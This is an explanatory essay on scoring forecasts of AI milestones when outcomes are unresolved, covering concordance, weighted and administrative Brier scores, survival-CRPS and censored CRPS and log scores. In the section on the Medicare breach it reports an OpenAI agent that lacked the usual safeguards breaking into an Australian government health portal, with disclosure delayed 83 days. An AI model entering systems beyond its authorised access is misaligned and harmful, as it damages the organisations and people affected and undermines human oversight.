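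The true curve for odd-year events is always ahead of or level with the curve for the other kind, because odd-year events get a year's head start. In a mixed pair, with one event of each kind, the odd-year event comes first 60% of the time, so the true curves order the pair correctly 60% of the time. Two events of the same kind have identical curves, so the pair earns half a point. Half of all pairs are mixed, so the true forecast should score about 0.55. In a simulated sample of 1,000, with some events unresolved, it scored 0.541.

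Rindt and colleagues then built a false forecast in which the odd-year curve is ahead during odd years and the even-year curve is ahead during even years. Whichever event happens first, its curve is ahead at that moment, so every mixed pair counts as correct. The false forecast scored 0.749, although it was no better at predicting which event would come first.

In general, the best report orders the curves by hazard, the chance that an event happens now if it hasn't happened yet. Honest cumulative curves also reflect the whole past, so their order can be different. Sierra and colleagues mention a 2025 index by Gandy and Matcham that uses hazards and is proper under certain conditions.

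### What a forecaster paid by concordance would do

A forecaster scored by Harrell's index has no incentive to get the dates right, only their order. Late could submit 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years, or 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, and get the same score. Early should break the tie between C and D on even the slightest hunch, because a tie scores half a point, the same as a random guess would on average.

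The scoring date can also change which order is best to submit. Suppose one milestone has a 45% chance of happening this year and will otherwise take decades, while another is sure to happen in year 5. The second is more likely to come first, and its median date is much earlier. But if the scorer compares them at year 3, the pair counts only if the first milestone has happened, so ranking it first can't be marked wrong. A forecaster who will be scored at year 3 should therefore move up milestones that might happen soon, even if they probably won't. This is a milder form of the bias from scoring only resolved milestones.

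Some evidence from machine learning suggests that rewarding good rankings can produce poor probabilities. Rindt and colleagues compared several models on five data sets. DeepHit, a neural network trained partly to rank cases, had the highest concordance on four of the five. It also had the worst log-likelihood on four, though the researchers had to approximate its figure. Log-likelihood measures how much probability a model gave to what happened.

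### The argument over using it

Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers rely far too much on concordance. They reviewed 92 papers from 2023 to 2025 on predicting the time to an event, mostly from machine learning and medicine. Harrell's index appeared in 67% of the papers, Antolini's in 14% and Uno's in 8%. About 72% of the papers used measures that didn't match their stated aims, failed to deal properly with unresolved cases, or both. In a typical mismatch, researchers set out to predict when something will happen but report only how well they ranked the cases.

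Lillelund and colleagues also consider the argument that models with better concordance tend to do better on other measures. They reply that good ranking doesn't guarantee good probabilities or dates. Rindt and colleagues' results support this reply, since the rank correlation between concordance and log-likelihood was only 0.17 across many versions of one model. A second argument for the index is that any bias from unresolved cases affects every model on the same data, so comparisons remain fair. This is more plausible for milestones scored on a single day, because every forecaster faces the same pairs. But the bias can still favour one forecaster over another, as the quick long shot shows.

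The best case for concordance is that some decisions depend only on order. Lillelund and colleagues recommend measures of ranking when the goal is to decide which patients should get a scarce treatment first. A team that can prepare for only one AI risk at a time needs to know which is likely to arrive first, and may not need the date.

Concordance also separates knowledge of the order from errors about the overall pace of AI. A forecaster who expects everything to take twice as long as it does will get every date wrong without affecting their score for the order. This is useful because Todd found that almost everyone underestimated the pace over the period. A score based on dates would penalise nearly all of them, including any who knew which capabilities would come first.

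Misjudging the overall pace of AI progress can't explain why the experts in Alexander's comparison ranked the tasks so badly, because speeding up or slowing down every forecast by the same factor would not have changed their order.

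## The Brier score: scoring probabilities at chosen dates

Concordance grades only the order of the milestones. The Brier score at a date tests the forecaster's probabilities directly. The scorer picks a date s, reads F(s) off the forecaster's curve, and computes

(F(s) − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the milestone has happened by s and 0 if it hasn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who says 50% to everything always gets 0.25. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the same squared penalty as in the die example, so it is strictly proper for the probability F(s).

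The scorer can include unresolved milestones at any date up to the scoring date. At year 3, D and E both count as 0, and their penalties for that date will never change.

| Milestone | Outcome at year 3 | Early's penalty | Late's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.000 | 0.016 |
| B | 1 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| C | 1 | 0.125 | 0.354 |
| D | 0 | 0.418 | 0.052 |
| E | 0 | 0.164 | 0.015 |
| Average | | 0.145 | 0.112 |

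Early does better on the three milestones that happened, and Late does better on the two that didn't. Late scores better overall, mainly because Early gave D a 65% chance. Late also scores better at year 1 (0.074 against Early's 0.102) and at year 2 (0.086 against 0.130).

### How the choice of date changes the ranking

Late leads at years 1, 2 and 3, but not on every date in between. Just before A happens, half a year in, Early's score is 0.079 and Late's is 0.024. When A happens, Late's score jumps to 0.107, while Early's stays the same because Early gave A exactly a 50% chance of happening by then. Early also leads when B happens, by 0.104 to 0.110, and when C happens, by 0.134 to 0.135. Late soon retakes the lead each time, so the lead changes six times in three years.

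A scorer who checked the forecasts whenever a milestone happened would therefore always rank Early first, while one who checked once a year would always rank Late first. This is another example of the forecaster's dilemma. The score is proper only if the choice of dates doesn't depend on what happens, so the scorer should fix them in advance.

Scoring at a single date also tests only one point on the curve. Two forecasters who each give a milestone a 60% chance within three years get the same score at year 3, even if one expects it next month and the other doesn't expect it before the third year. Scoring at several dates tests more of the curve, and adding up the scores over all dates leads to CRPS, the subject of the next section.

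### Why distant milestones score near zero

If a milestone has a true probability p of happening by date s and a forecaster reports r, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term is the expected penalty for a forecaster who reports the true chance, and the second is the penalty added by reporting a different one. Both are tiny for an event that is very unlikely to happen by s. When the true chance is 1%, reporting 1% gives an expected penalty of 0.0099, and reporting 2% gives 0.0100. When the true chance is 25%, reporting 50% instead of 25% raises the expected penalty from 0.1875 to 0.25, an increase 625 times as large.

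Scores on distant milestones are therefore close to zero for almost everyone, so including many of them lowers almost everyone's average. Suppose the scorer added 95 remote milestones to the invented data set, and both forecasters gave each almost no chance of happening by year 3. If none of them happened, Early's average would fall from 0.145 to 0.007 and Late's from 0.112 to 0.006, although neither had become a better forecaster. An average of 0.05 on one list may reflect less skill than 0.15 on another, so scorers should compare forecasters only on the same milestones and dates.

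The Brier score is also a weak test of forecasts about rare disasters, because it gives similar scores to forecasts that most people would consider very different. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98, and one who gave it a 0.01% chance scores 1.00.

### Weights for cases that drop out

Questions on a forecasting website open on different days, so some have a longer history than others. Medical researchers usually handle this by giving extra weight to the cases they can still observe, as in Uno's version of concordance.

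Suppose a website has 100 questions, half of them opened three years ago and half one year ago. Each milestone has a 20% chance of happening in the first year after its question opens and a 20% chance of happening in the second. An honest forecaster therefore gives each one a 40% chance within two years. If events go exactly as expected, the scorer who wants a Brier score at two years has this record:

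| What happened within two years | Older questions | Newer questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened in the first year | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Happened in the second year | 10 | not yet known | 2 |
| Did not happen | 30 | not yet known | 2 |

The two-year outcome is unknown for 40 of the newer questions. If the scorer leaves those out, 30 of the remaining 60 milestones happened, and the forecaster who said 40% looks too cautious. Those 60 include the newer milestones that happened early, but none of the newer ones that will miss the two-year deadline.

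In 1999, Graf and colleagues proposed a weighted Brier score to correct this. Let K(t) be the probability that a case is still under observation at time t. The score at date s is the average, over all cases, of

- (1 − F(s))² / K(t) if the event happened at a time t up to s and the scorer saw it,
- F(s)² / K(s) if the case is still under observation after s and the event hasn't happened by then,
- 0 if observation ended before s without an event.

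Statisticians call this inverse probability of censoring weighting. On the website, K is 1 during the first year and ½ during the second. The 20 milestones that happened in the first year count once each, and the 40 older questions in the other two rows count double. The weighted totals are 40 successes and 60 failures, which is the correct ratio.

The correction works only if the end of observation is unrelated to the event. A patient who leaves a trial must be as likely to fall ill as a similar patient who stays. Graf's weights also require everyone to have the same chance of leaving, whatever their age or condition. In 2006, Gerds and Schumacher relaxed this by letting K depend on a patient's characteristics, so leaving and falling ill need to be unrelated only among patients with the same characteristics. In both versions, K(s) must be above zero, because no weight can make up for cases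 that nobody could have observed.

Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, prove that the weighted score is strictly proper under independent censoring if every case eventually ends, either with the event or with the loss of the patient to follow-up. When some cases never end, they find that the score rewards forecasts that are too early, but this is because their calculation leaves those cases out of the expected score. Suppose 40% of milestones happen within two years, 40% happen later and 20% never happen. Leaving out the last group raises the two-year share from 40% to 50%. A scorer can avoid the bias by counting those milestones as "not yet" at every date up to the scoring date.

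### When forecasters know the cut-off

The weights assume that every question has a 50% chance of being observable at two years, but a forecaster who can see when each question opened can tell which ones are old enough. A one-year-old question can count in the two-year score only if its milestone has already happened, so the best-scoring two-year forecast for it is 100%. On the website, a forecaster who gives 40% to every question gets a weighted score of 0.240. Raising only the newer questions to 100% improves this to 0.204, although most of their milestones won't happen within two years.

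*The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) analyses this problem. "Administrative" means that observation ends on a date known for every case, such as the last day of a study. If the scorer puts those dates into the formula, K is 1 until a case's end date and 0 afterwards, which breaks the requirement that K stay above zero. The formula is then equivalent to leaving out every unknown outcome. Kvamme and Borgan show that a forecaster scores best by reporting the honest curve up to the end date and jumping to 100% after it. The back-test question about a Sudanese civil war had the same defect.

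Their alternative, the administrative Brier score, uses no weights. A case counts at date s only if its own end date is s or later, whether or not the event has happened. The score is the ordinary average of (F(s) − outcome)² over the cases that count. On the website, all 100 questions count at one year, but only the 50 older ones count at two. The two-year score excludes the newer questions, both the ten whose milestones have already happened and the forty whose milestones haven't. Of the 50 older milestones, 20 happened, which is 40% again. Forecasting 100% on a newer question doesn't improve the two-year score.

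Kvamme and Borgan tested the scores on simulated data in which every case had the same true curve. They trained neural networks on 10,000 cases, discarding each case after its observation ended, which biases a network towards early events. One network also received information that revealed each case's end date. Its forecasts followed the true curve until that date and then jumped to near-certainty. The weighted score ranked this network above the true curve, whether the weights were standard or used the known end dates. The administrative score ranked the true curve first, but the network scored almost as well because most of its errors were at dates after the end date, which the administrative score ignores.

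Kvamme and Borgan describe this as a worst case, and their other simulations are less alarming. When the end dates were hard to work out from the available information, scores weighted with estimated weights were correctly better for a sound method than for the biased one. When the end dates were easy to work out, the biased method could get better weighted scores, although standard weights that ignored the characteristics of each case still worked well. In both simulations, the end dates were unrelated to the timing of the events.

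They also compared the scores on real data about when customers cancelled a music-streaming subscription. The standard weighted score rated the biased method better at later times, while the administrative score rated the sound one better. Nobody knows the true curves for those customers, so this is weaker evidence than the simulations, but the scores disagreed in the direction expected from the theory.

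### Which version suits AI questions

The administrative version is the better choice for AI questions that open on different days. The scorer already knows every end date, so there is nothing to estimate. Kvamme and Borgan expect the bias to matter mostly for flexible machine-learning methods, because a simple statistical model is unlikely to work out the end dates. But human forecasters can usually tell the end date from the opening date on the question's page, so the bias could affect their scores too.

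The weighted version would be questionable even if nobody tried to exploit it, because it assumes that newer questions will resolve in their second year much as older ones did. If AI progress has sped up, or if people now write questions about nearer milestones, the newer questions will resolve faster and the older ones will be a poor guide to them. The administrative version doesn't need this assumption, because its two-year score covers only questions that are at least two years old.

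*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) derives almost the same rule from the general principle of cutting off the forecast in the same way as the outcome, then applying an ordinary proper score. For a one-year-old question scored at two years, the forecast and the outcome both become "one year or more", so every forecaster scores 0. Kvamme and Borgan's version also removes the question from the average, because otherwise these zeros would improve the averages of forecasters who answered many new questions.

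The sample is smaller at later dates because fewer questions are old enough to count. If questions opened at a steady rate over the past three years, about two-thirds of them count at one year, one-third at two years and almost none at three. The mix of questions also changes with the date, so a forecaster may score worse at two years than at one only because the older questions were harder. A scorer comparing the two dates should use only questions old enough to count at both.

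Zobolas and colleagues point out that Kvamme and Borgan don't formally prove their score proper. For AI questions that proof is short, because the opening date alone decides whether a question counts, and each question that counts gets an ordinary Brier score, which is proper. They also object that the administrative version assumes the known cut-off is the only reason for a missing outcome, and this objection is harder to answer.

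### Outcomes that go missing because of the event

The outcome of an AI question can also go unobserved for reasons connected to the milestone itself. Statisticians call this informative censoring, and neither version of the Brier score corrects for it.

Retiring a benchmark can bias which questions get scored. Suppose a question asks whether any model will score 95% on a certain test by the end of next year. The people who run the test may retire it once scores get close to the maximum, because it no longer separates the best models. The question then can't be resolved, just when "yes" was becoming likely. Cancelling questions can cause a similar bias. Ambiguous wording often goes unnoticed until something happens that almost fits it, and the website may then cancel the question. If nothing like that happens, the question resolves "no".

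Suppose 100 questions each have a 30% chance of "yes", and the website annuls a third of those that would have resolved "yes". The record then shows 20 "yes" outcomes out of 90, or 22%, so a forecaster who correctly said 30% appears to have guessed too high. A scorer who knew the annulment rate could correct for this by counting each remaining "yes" one and a half times. But the scorer can't work out that rate from the record, because the annulled questions have no recorded outcome.

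The scorer can still check whether the missing outcomes could change the ranking by calculating the scores twice, first with every annulled question resolved in the first forecaster's favor, then with every one resolved in the second's. If the same forecaster leads both times, the annulments don't affect the ranking.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the scorer can't tell a capability that exists only inside a laboratory from one that doesn't exist. If a laboratory had reached milestone D in year 2 and told nobody, the correct scores at year 3 would be 0.086 for Early and 0.221 for Late, and the public scores would rank the two in the wrong order. Hidden successes therefore favour forecasters who predict late dates.

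### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The federal government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

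Suppose a question had asked, "Will an AI agent hack a government website by 30 June 2026?" On 31 August, a scorer would have marked it "no" because there was no public report of such a hack.

| Forecast | Score in August, marked "no" | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The deadline had passed two months earlier, so the question looked resolved. Ordinary, weighted and administrative Brier scores would all have included the same wrong answer.

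Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, got into the portal early on 19 June while researching medical spending. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the agency's staff noticed the message the next day. OpenAI's own records therefore contained the correct answer throughout the second half of August, but an employee who had read them and forecast 100% would have received the worst possible score.

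One remedy is to wait before scoring. A scorer who had waited until 30 September would have had the right answer, because OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September. A scorer who allows three months for disclosure would score forecasts only for dates at least three months in the past. It's hard to know how long is enough, because the delays in known incidents are right-truncated, like the COVID-19 data. A recent incident that will take two years to come out isn't on the list yet. An earlier hack than the "first known" one may also come to light and make the milestone's date earlier, so scorers should keep the original forecasts and recalculate when the record changes.

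The other remedy is to ask about public reports instead of events. The question "Will there be a credible public report by 31 August of an AI agent hacking a government website?" had a clear answer of "no" on 31 August. But to answer it in advance, forecasters also have to predict how quickly companies and governments disclose incidents, which can change even if AI doesn't. In November, the Australian government announced plans to penalise AI companies that don't "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents. If faster notification also leads to faster publication, then once the law takes effect, incidents will be publicly reported sooner, even if agents hack websites no more often.

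## CRPS and log scores when some outcomes are still unknown

A Brier score tests one point on the curve, so the ranking can depend on the date the scorer picks. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, avoids that choice by adding up the Brier score over all dates:

CRPS(F, t) = ∫₀^∞ (F(s) − 1{t ≤ s})² ds,

where 1{t ≤ s} is 1 if the milestone has happened by time s and 0 if it hasn't. Until the event, forecasters pay for any probability they put on its having happened already. After the event, they pay for any probability they put on its still being to come. The result is a length of time, and lower is better.

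If the forecast is a single date x, the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at x. The squared difference is 1 between x and the true time and 0 everywhere else, so the CRPS equals the absolute error. This lets a scorer compare single dates and full curves on one scale. Forecasters can expect a lower penalty for reporting the full curve they believe than for reporting a single date. For example, someone who believes the curve is exponential with a median of four years expects a penalty of 2.9 years for reporting the whole curve and 4.0 years for reporting only "four years".

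The formula requires the true time t, which nobody knows for milestones D and E. Scoring only A, B and C gives Early a score of 0.365 and Late a score of 0.769, but this has the usual bias towards early dates.

### Survival-CRPS

In 2020, Avati and colleagues proposed survival-CRPS, a version of the CRPS for data with unresolved cases. A case whose event was observed gets the full CRPS. If the event had not happened when observation ended, at time c, the case gets only the part of the CRPS up to c, which is ∫₀^c F(s)² ds.

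This scores the time after the cut-off unevenly, even though it uses everything the scorer knows about each case. It penalizes a low probability at later dates if the event was observed, but doesn't penalize a high probability at those dates if it wasn't, so a high forecast for them can only help the forecaster's score.

Rindt and colleagues give an example. Suppose events take 100 months on average, with an exponential distribution, and observation of each case ends at a random time, after 10 months on average. Only one case in eleven then has its event while someone is watching. These are the expected penalties for the true forecast and for a false one with a mean of 25 months:

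| Part of the penalty | True forecast (mean 100) | False forecast (mean 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event or cut-off | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| After an observed event | 3.85 | 0.66 |
| Total | 3.96 | 1.68 |

The false forecast scores much worse over the time before the event or cut-off, but its advantage afterwards is larger, so its total score is better. When Rindt and colleagues simulated a million cases, with every event forced to happen by month 200, the true forecast scored 3.88 and the false one 1.65, where lower is better.

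The best-scoring report is even further from the truth. At each date s, it equals the share of cases with a known status in which the event has happened. This share excludes cases that dropped out before s without an event but still includes all those that had an event. At 50 months, the best-scoring report gives a probability of 96%, when the true probability is 39%. Its median is 23 months, compared with a true median of 69.

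CRPS stays proper when it is given a weight of 1 during observation and 0 afterwards. Avati and colleagues argued that survival-CRPS was proper because they took it to be this weighted score. But Rindt and colleagues show that survival-CRPS has an extra term, the integral of (1 − F(s))² after the cut-off, which applies only to observed events.

The flaw may also matter for training models. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) compares neural networks trained on three medical data sets with different scores as the training target. Networks trained on survival-CRPS did worse on a log score than those trained on censored versions of the log score or Brier score. The test favoured the log-trained networks, which had been trained on nearly the same score, but not the Brier-trained ones.

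### Cutting off the forecast too

The repair is to censor the forecast in the same way as the outcome, and then apply an ordinary proper score. At scoring date τ, the outcome is either an exact time before τ or "τ or later". The censored forecast keeps F(s) up to τ and puts all the remaining probability on "τ or later", so its curve jumps to 1 at τ. From then on the forecast and the outcome both equal 1, and the squared difference is zero. What remains is the censored CRPS:

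∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{t ≤ s})² ds.

For an unresolved milestone, the indicator is 0 up to τ, so the penalty is ∫₀^τ F(s)² ds. Taggart and colleagues show that this score is strictly proper for the part of the curve before τ, as a special case of a general theorem by de Punder and colleagues. This holds because the censored outcome is a random quantity that the scorer always observes, and the censored forecast is the forecaster's honest distribution for it.

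| Milestone | Early, full CRPS | Late, full CRPS | Early, censored CRPS | Late, censored CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.139 | 0.376 | 0.139 | 0.365 |
| B | 0.356 | 0.603 | 0.345 | 0.423 |
| C | 0.598 | 1.328 | 0.418 | 0.307 |
| D | not yet known | not yet known | 0.532 | 0.056 |
| E | not yet known | not yet known | 0.186 | 0.015 |
| Average | 0.365 | 0.769 | 0.324 | 0.233 |

Late wins on the censored CRPS, mostly because of D. Late also wins on C, even though C happened at 2.5 years and Early's median of two years was closer than Late's four. Early's penalty was 0.343, because for much of the time before C happened, it gave a fairly high probability that C already had. Late's penalty for doubting that C had happened was only 0.193 by year 3, and the score doesn't yet include the other 1.02 that those doubts would add in the long run. The censored CRPS therefore penalizes a forecast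 only lightly for being too late when the event happens shortly before τ. This doesn't make the score improper, because a forecaster can't know in advance which events will happen just before τ.

Survival-CRPS uses the full columns for A, B and C and the censored columns for D and E. It gives Early 0.362 and Late 0.476, so Early wins again. Late could improve its score by keeping the same curves up to year 3 and then making the absurd claim that everything still outstanding will happen immediately. This would lower Late's survival-CRPS to 0.233, and the same trick would lower Early's to 0.324. These equal the censored scores, which the forecasters could have received for their honest forecasts.

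The censored CRPS, which adds up Brier scores, is also steadier than the Brier score. Over three years, the lead on the Brier score changed six times, while Late led on the censored CRPS at every scoring date.

A scorer who has probabilities for only a series of dates can approximate the integral by adding up the Brier scores at those dates. The scores at years 1, 2 and 3 add up to 0.377 for Early and 0.272 for Late, a little above the exact figures because each score is applied to the whole year before it. The scorer can also give some dates more weight than others, for example if a decision depends on what happens by year 3. The score stays strictly proper for the part of the curve up to τ as long as the weights there are positive and don't depend on the outcomes.

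Some forecasts come as a set of simulated scenarios, each with its own event time. The scorer caps these times and the outcome at τ. The penalty is the average distance from the scenarios to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two scenarios. Taggart and colleagues did this for two flood-forecasting systems, one with 12 scenarios per forecast and the other with 32. The river usually stayed below even the minor flood level during the seven-day window, but the difference between the systems' average penalties, 3.29 hours for the first and 3.74 for the second, was still statistically significant. For major floods, the averages were 0.001 and 0.009 hours. As with the Brier score, these penalties are tiny mostly because the event is so rare.

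### The censored log score

The same method works for the log score, which in its ordinary form is −ln f(t), where f is the forecaster's probability density. After censoring, the forecast consists of a density up to τ and a lump of probability, 1 − F(τ), on "τ or later". The penalty is

- −ln f(t) if the milestone happened at a time t before τ,
- −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it is unresolved.

Early averages 1.05 over the five milestones and Late averages 0.97, so Late wins by a smaller proportion than on the censored CRPS. Scoring only A, B and C would have put Early ahead, with 1.23 against Late's 1.49.

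The size of a log score means little by itself, because it depends on the unit of time. A density per month is a twelfth of a density per year, so switching from years to months adds ln 12, about 2.5, to the penalty for every resolved milestone. Both forecasters' penalties rise equally, so the gap between them stays the same. Switching to log-time doesn't change that gap either, but it can change a ranking by CRPS.

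### Five forecasters and 10,000 failures

Taggart and colleagues tested these scores on the 10,000 simulated product failures mentioned earlier. The time to each failure was the sum of three random waits, averaging three months, two months and one month. The five forecasters knew different things:

- Lucy knew only the overall distribution.
- Muli knew the first wait.
- Hannah knew the first two waits.
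- Penny knew the first two, but assumed that the third would average half a month.
- Omar knew the first two, but assumed that the third would average three months.

Lucy, Muli and Hannah all made the best use of what they knew, so a sound score should rank Muli above Lucy, and Hannah above everyone.

| Score (lower is better) | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all outcomes known | 1.374 | 0.949 | 0.495 | 0.576 | 1.001 |
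| CRPS, only failures within 4 months | 1.749 | 0.841 | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 |
| Survival-CRPS at 2 months | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Censored CRPS at 6 months | 0.627 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
| Censored CRPS at 12 months | 1.339 | 0.920 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 |
| Censored log score at 6 months | 1.475 | 1.140 | 0.546 | 0.711 | 0.786 |
| Censored log score at 12 months | 2.243 | 1.827 | 0.969 | 1.260 | 1.397 |

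Penny, who expects failures too soon, ranks first on the two improper scores, and Hannah ranks first on all the others. The best forecaster still ranks first on the censored scores, even though about 45% of the products were still working at six months.

Whether Muli or Omar has the better censored CRPS depends on τ. Omar is ahead at 6 months and Muli at 12. Omar's greater knowledge helps with the earlier dates, but Omar's forecasts for the last wait are far too long, which hurts with the later ones. When Taggart and colleagues plotted the Brier score at each date, Omar scored better up to about 6.5 months and Muli scored better after about 7.

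Both rankings are valid. Omar's forecasts are more useful for deciding whether to replace a part within six months, while Muli's are more useful for planning for month 10. Propriety ensures that the true distribution scores best on average, but it doesn't determine the order of two forecasters who are imperfect in different ways, as in nearly all comparisons between human forecasters. A scorer who reports one censored CRPS should therefore also show the Brier score at each date, so that readers can check the dates that matter to them.

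Two proper scores can also rank forecasters differently on the same date. At 12 months, Muli is slightly ahead on the censored CRPS, while Omar is well ahead on the log score. The log score depends on how much density a forecaster assigned to the moment of failure. Omar often assigned it a high density, because the last wait was usually short and Omar's density was highest at the start of the wait. CRPS penalizes the long tail after that peak more than the log score does.

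### Percentiles and intervals

Many AI forecasts give only a few percentiles, not a full distribution. The standard score for a percentile penalizes early and late errors at different rates, except at the median. If x is a forecaster's 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each year the event comes after x and 0.1 for each year it comes before. The expected penalty is lowest when x is the date by which the event has a 90% chance of happening. For a median, both rates are 0.5, so the penalty is half the absolute error.

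Under censoring, the scorer caps both the forecast and the outcome at τ, as with the medians earlier. This works because capping and taking a percentile give the same result in either order. If the 90th percentile is 12 years and τ is 3 years, the 90th percentile of the capped distribution is 3 years.

An interval from the 25th to the 75th percentile needs two such scores, one for each end. Their sum is a quarter of the interval's width, plus the distance from the outcome to the interval if the outcome lies outside it. Late's interval for D runs from 3.3 to 16 years. After capping, both ends are "3 or later", which is also the outcome, so Late's penalty is zero. Early's interval for D runs from 0.8 to 4 years, and its capped width gives a penalty of 0.54. Over the five milestones, Early's average penalty is 0.40 and Late's is 0.25. All ten intervals contain the capped outcome, so the difference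 comes entirely from their capped widths.

Taggart and colleagues applied this score to forecasts of when the wind in Sydney's Botany Bay would first exceed 15 knots during an 18-hour window. They used the errors from 2023 to turn each single predicted time in 2024 into an interval. The average penalty fell from 6.02 hours to 2.66. If a weather model predicted no such wind, they entered a time of 1,000 hours, but any time above 18 hours would have given the same scores.

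Scoring high percentiles does little to distinguish forecasters until τ is late. In the failure simulation, Lucy's and Muli's 90th percentiles scored almost the same at six months, because both had named dates after month 6 in about 97% of cases and capping made those dates identical. It took 500,000 cases to show that Muli was better.

When outcomes are capped at τ, a score can't reliably reward forecasters for reporting their true means, because those means depend on dates after τ. Suppose a milestone has a 90% chance of happening at year 1 and will otherwise happen at year 5. The mean is 1.4 years. If the alternative is year 15 instead, the mean is 2.4 years. If τ is year 3, a scorer can't tell the two beliefs apart at that point. With squared error and the capped outcome, a forecaster with either belief would do best by reporting 1.2 years.

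### Cut-offs that vary from case to case

The scorer knows τ for every AI forecast, so they can compute a separate censored score for each one, even when the forecasts were made on different days. Forecasts with a longer τ have had more time to build up a CRPS penalty and will dominate the total. To avoid this, the scorer can divide each penalty by its τ, which keeps the score proper because τ doesn't depend on the outcome.

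In medicine, the cut-off is often known only for the patients who left before having the event. If a patient has a relapse after two years, nobody knows how much longer that patient would have stayed in the study. Jonkers and colleagues solve this by averaging the censored score over all the cut-offs that are still possible. Let K(s) be the probability that a case is still under observation at time s, as before. The averaged CRPS for an event observed at time y is

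∫₀^y F(s)² ds + ∫_y^∞ (K(s)/K(y)) (1 − F(s))² ds.

A case that left at time y without an event gets only the first integral.

Survival-CRPS uses the same formula but replaces K(s)/K(y) with 1. That ratio is the chance that someone would still have been watching at time s, and it reduces the later penalties by the right amount. In the example with a mean wait of 100 months, the true forecast has an expected averaged CRPS of 0.76 and the false one has 1.31, so the true forecast scores better.

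The averaged scores are proper if the cut-off is unrelated to the event, given what the forecaster knows about the case, and if the scorer has the right K. The scorer can estimate K from separate data, but must then use the same K for every forecaster.

That last condition rules out some existing methods. Yanagisawa proposed censored versions of several scores that fill in each missing outcome with a probability. Suppose a question is still unresolved after one year and the scorer wants a two-year score. The method counts the question partly as "happened" and partly as "didn't happen", in proportion to the chance of each. Yanagisawa proves that this is proper if the proportions are correct. But they depend on the true distribution, which nobody knows, so a scorer may be tempted to use the forecast itself instead. A forecaster who gives 100% by year two then gets zero penalty, because the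 forecast also fills in the missing outcome as "happened".

Jonkers and colleagues compared these methods in four simulated settings, each with one true forecast and four false ones. Their own versions of the log score, CRPS, Brier score and percentile score ranked the true forecast first every time. Yanagisawa's versions did too when given the correct proportions. When the proportions came from the forecasts instead, his version of CRPS ranked the true forecast second in two settings, and last in a setting where the false forecasts were built to exploit the method. His percentile score still ranked it first in all four. Jonkers and colleagues' scores gave mostly the same rankings when K had to be estimated.

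### The dispute over the log score

Rindt and colleagues recommend the censored log score because they proved it proper when the cut-off is unrelated to the event. For any given cut-off, a forecaster who believes F but reports G expects an extra penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two censored forecasts. This standard measure of how far one distribution is from another is never negative, so its average over random cut-offs can't be negative either.

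Yanagisawa objects that the proof assumes continuous time, while many models give probabilities only for intervals, such as years. Suppose each milestone has a 20% chance of happening in the first half of the year and a 40% chance over the whole year, and every question is scored after half a year. By then, 20% have resolved. The simple version of the log score treats the other 80% as if they had gone the full year without happening, so a forecast of 20% for the year scores best, even though the true chance is 40%. Yanagisawa advises using more than 16 intervals, which makes the error small.

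This warning is fair, but the problem is a careless calculation rather than the score itself. Someone scoring AI forecasts can avoid it by making an interval end exactly at τ, so that nothing is cut off in the middle of an interval, even with only three intervals.

Sonabend, Zobolas and colleagues (2024) raise a second objection in *Examining properness in the external validation of survival models*. They prove that the censored log score is strictly proper under certain conditions, one of which is that every case eventually ends, with either the event or a cut-off. If some cases never end, they find that a forecast can score better than the true probabilities by giving too little probability to "never". The cause seems to be the same as in their result for the weighted Brier score, and the problem doesn't arise if the scorer counts those cases as unresolved at τ.

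Sonabend and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each of ten sample sizes, from 10 cases to 10,000, looking for instances where a wrong forecast beat the true one on average by more than chance would explain. They found none for the log score. The dispute is mostly settled for AI milestones with a known scoring date, because the censored log score is proper if the forecasts are continuous or have an interval that ends at τ.

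### Near misses, tails and overconfidence

Both censored scores reward honest forecasts, but only the CRPS takes into account how far the forecast probability was from the actual date. Suppose two forecasters each spread 10% of their probability evenly over ten years. The first puts the other 90% in the three months after year 2, and the second puts it in the next three months. The milestone happens at 2.5 years. Both gave that moment a density of 1% per year, so both get a log penalty of 4.6. At year 3, the censored CRPS penalty is 0.29 for the first forecaster and 1.95 for the second.

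Most people would say that the first forecaster did better, and CRPS gives that forecaster the better score because it accounts for how far the forecast was from the actual date. The log score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to that date. Defenders of the log score can reply that the first forecaster was also 90% sure of something false.

The log score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than the censored CRPS does. If a milestone is unresolved at τ, a forecaster who gave it a 99% chance of happening by then gets a log penalty of 4.6. A forecaster who gave it 99.99% gets 9.2, and one who was certain gets an infinite penalty, which makes their average infinite however good their other forecasts are. The censored CRPS cannot exceed τ. With exponential curves and τ = 3, the 99% forecast gets a CRPS penalty of 2.04 and the 99.99% forecast gets 2.51.

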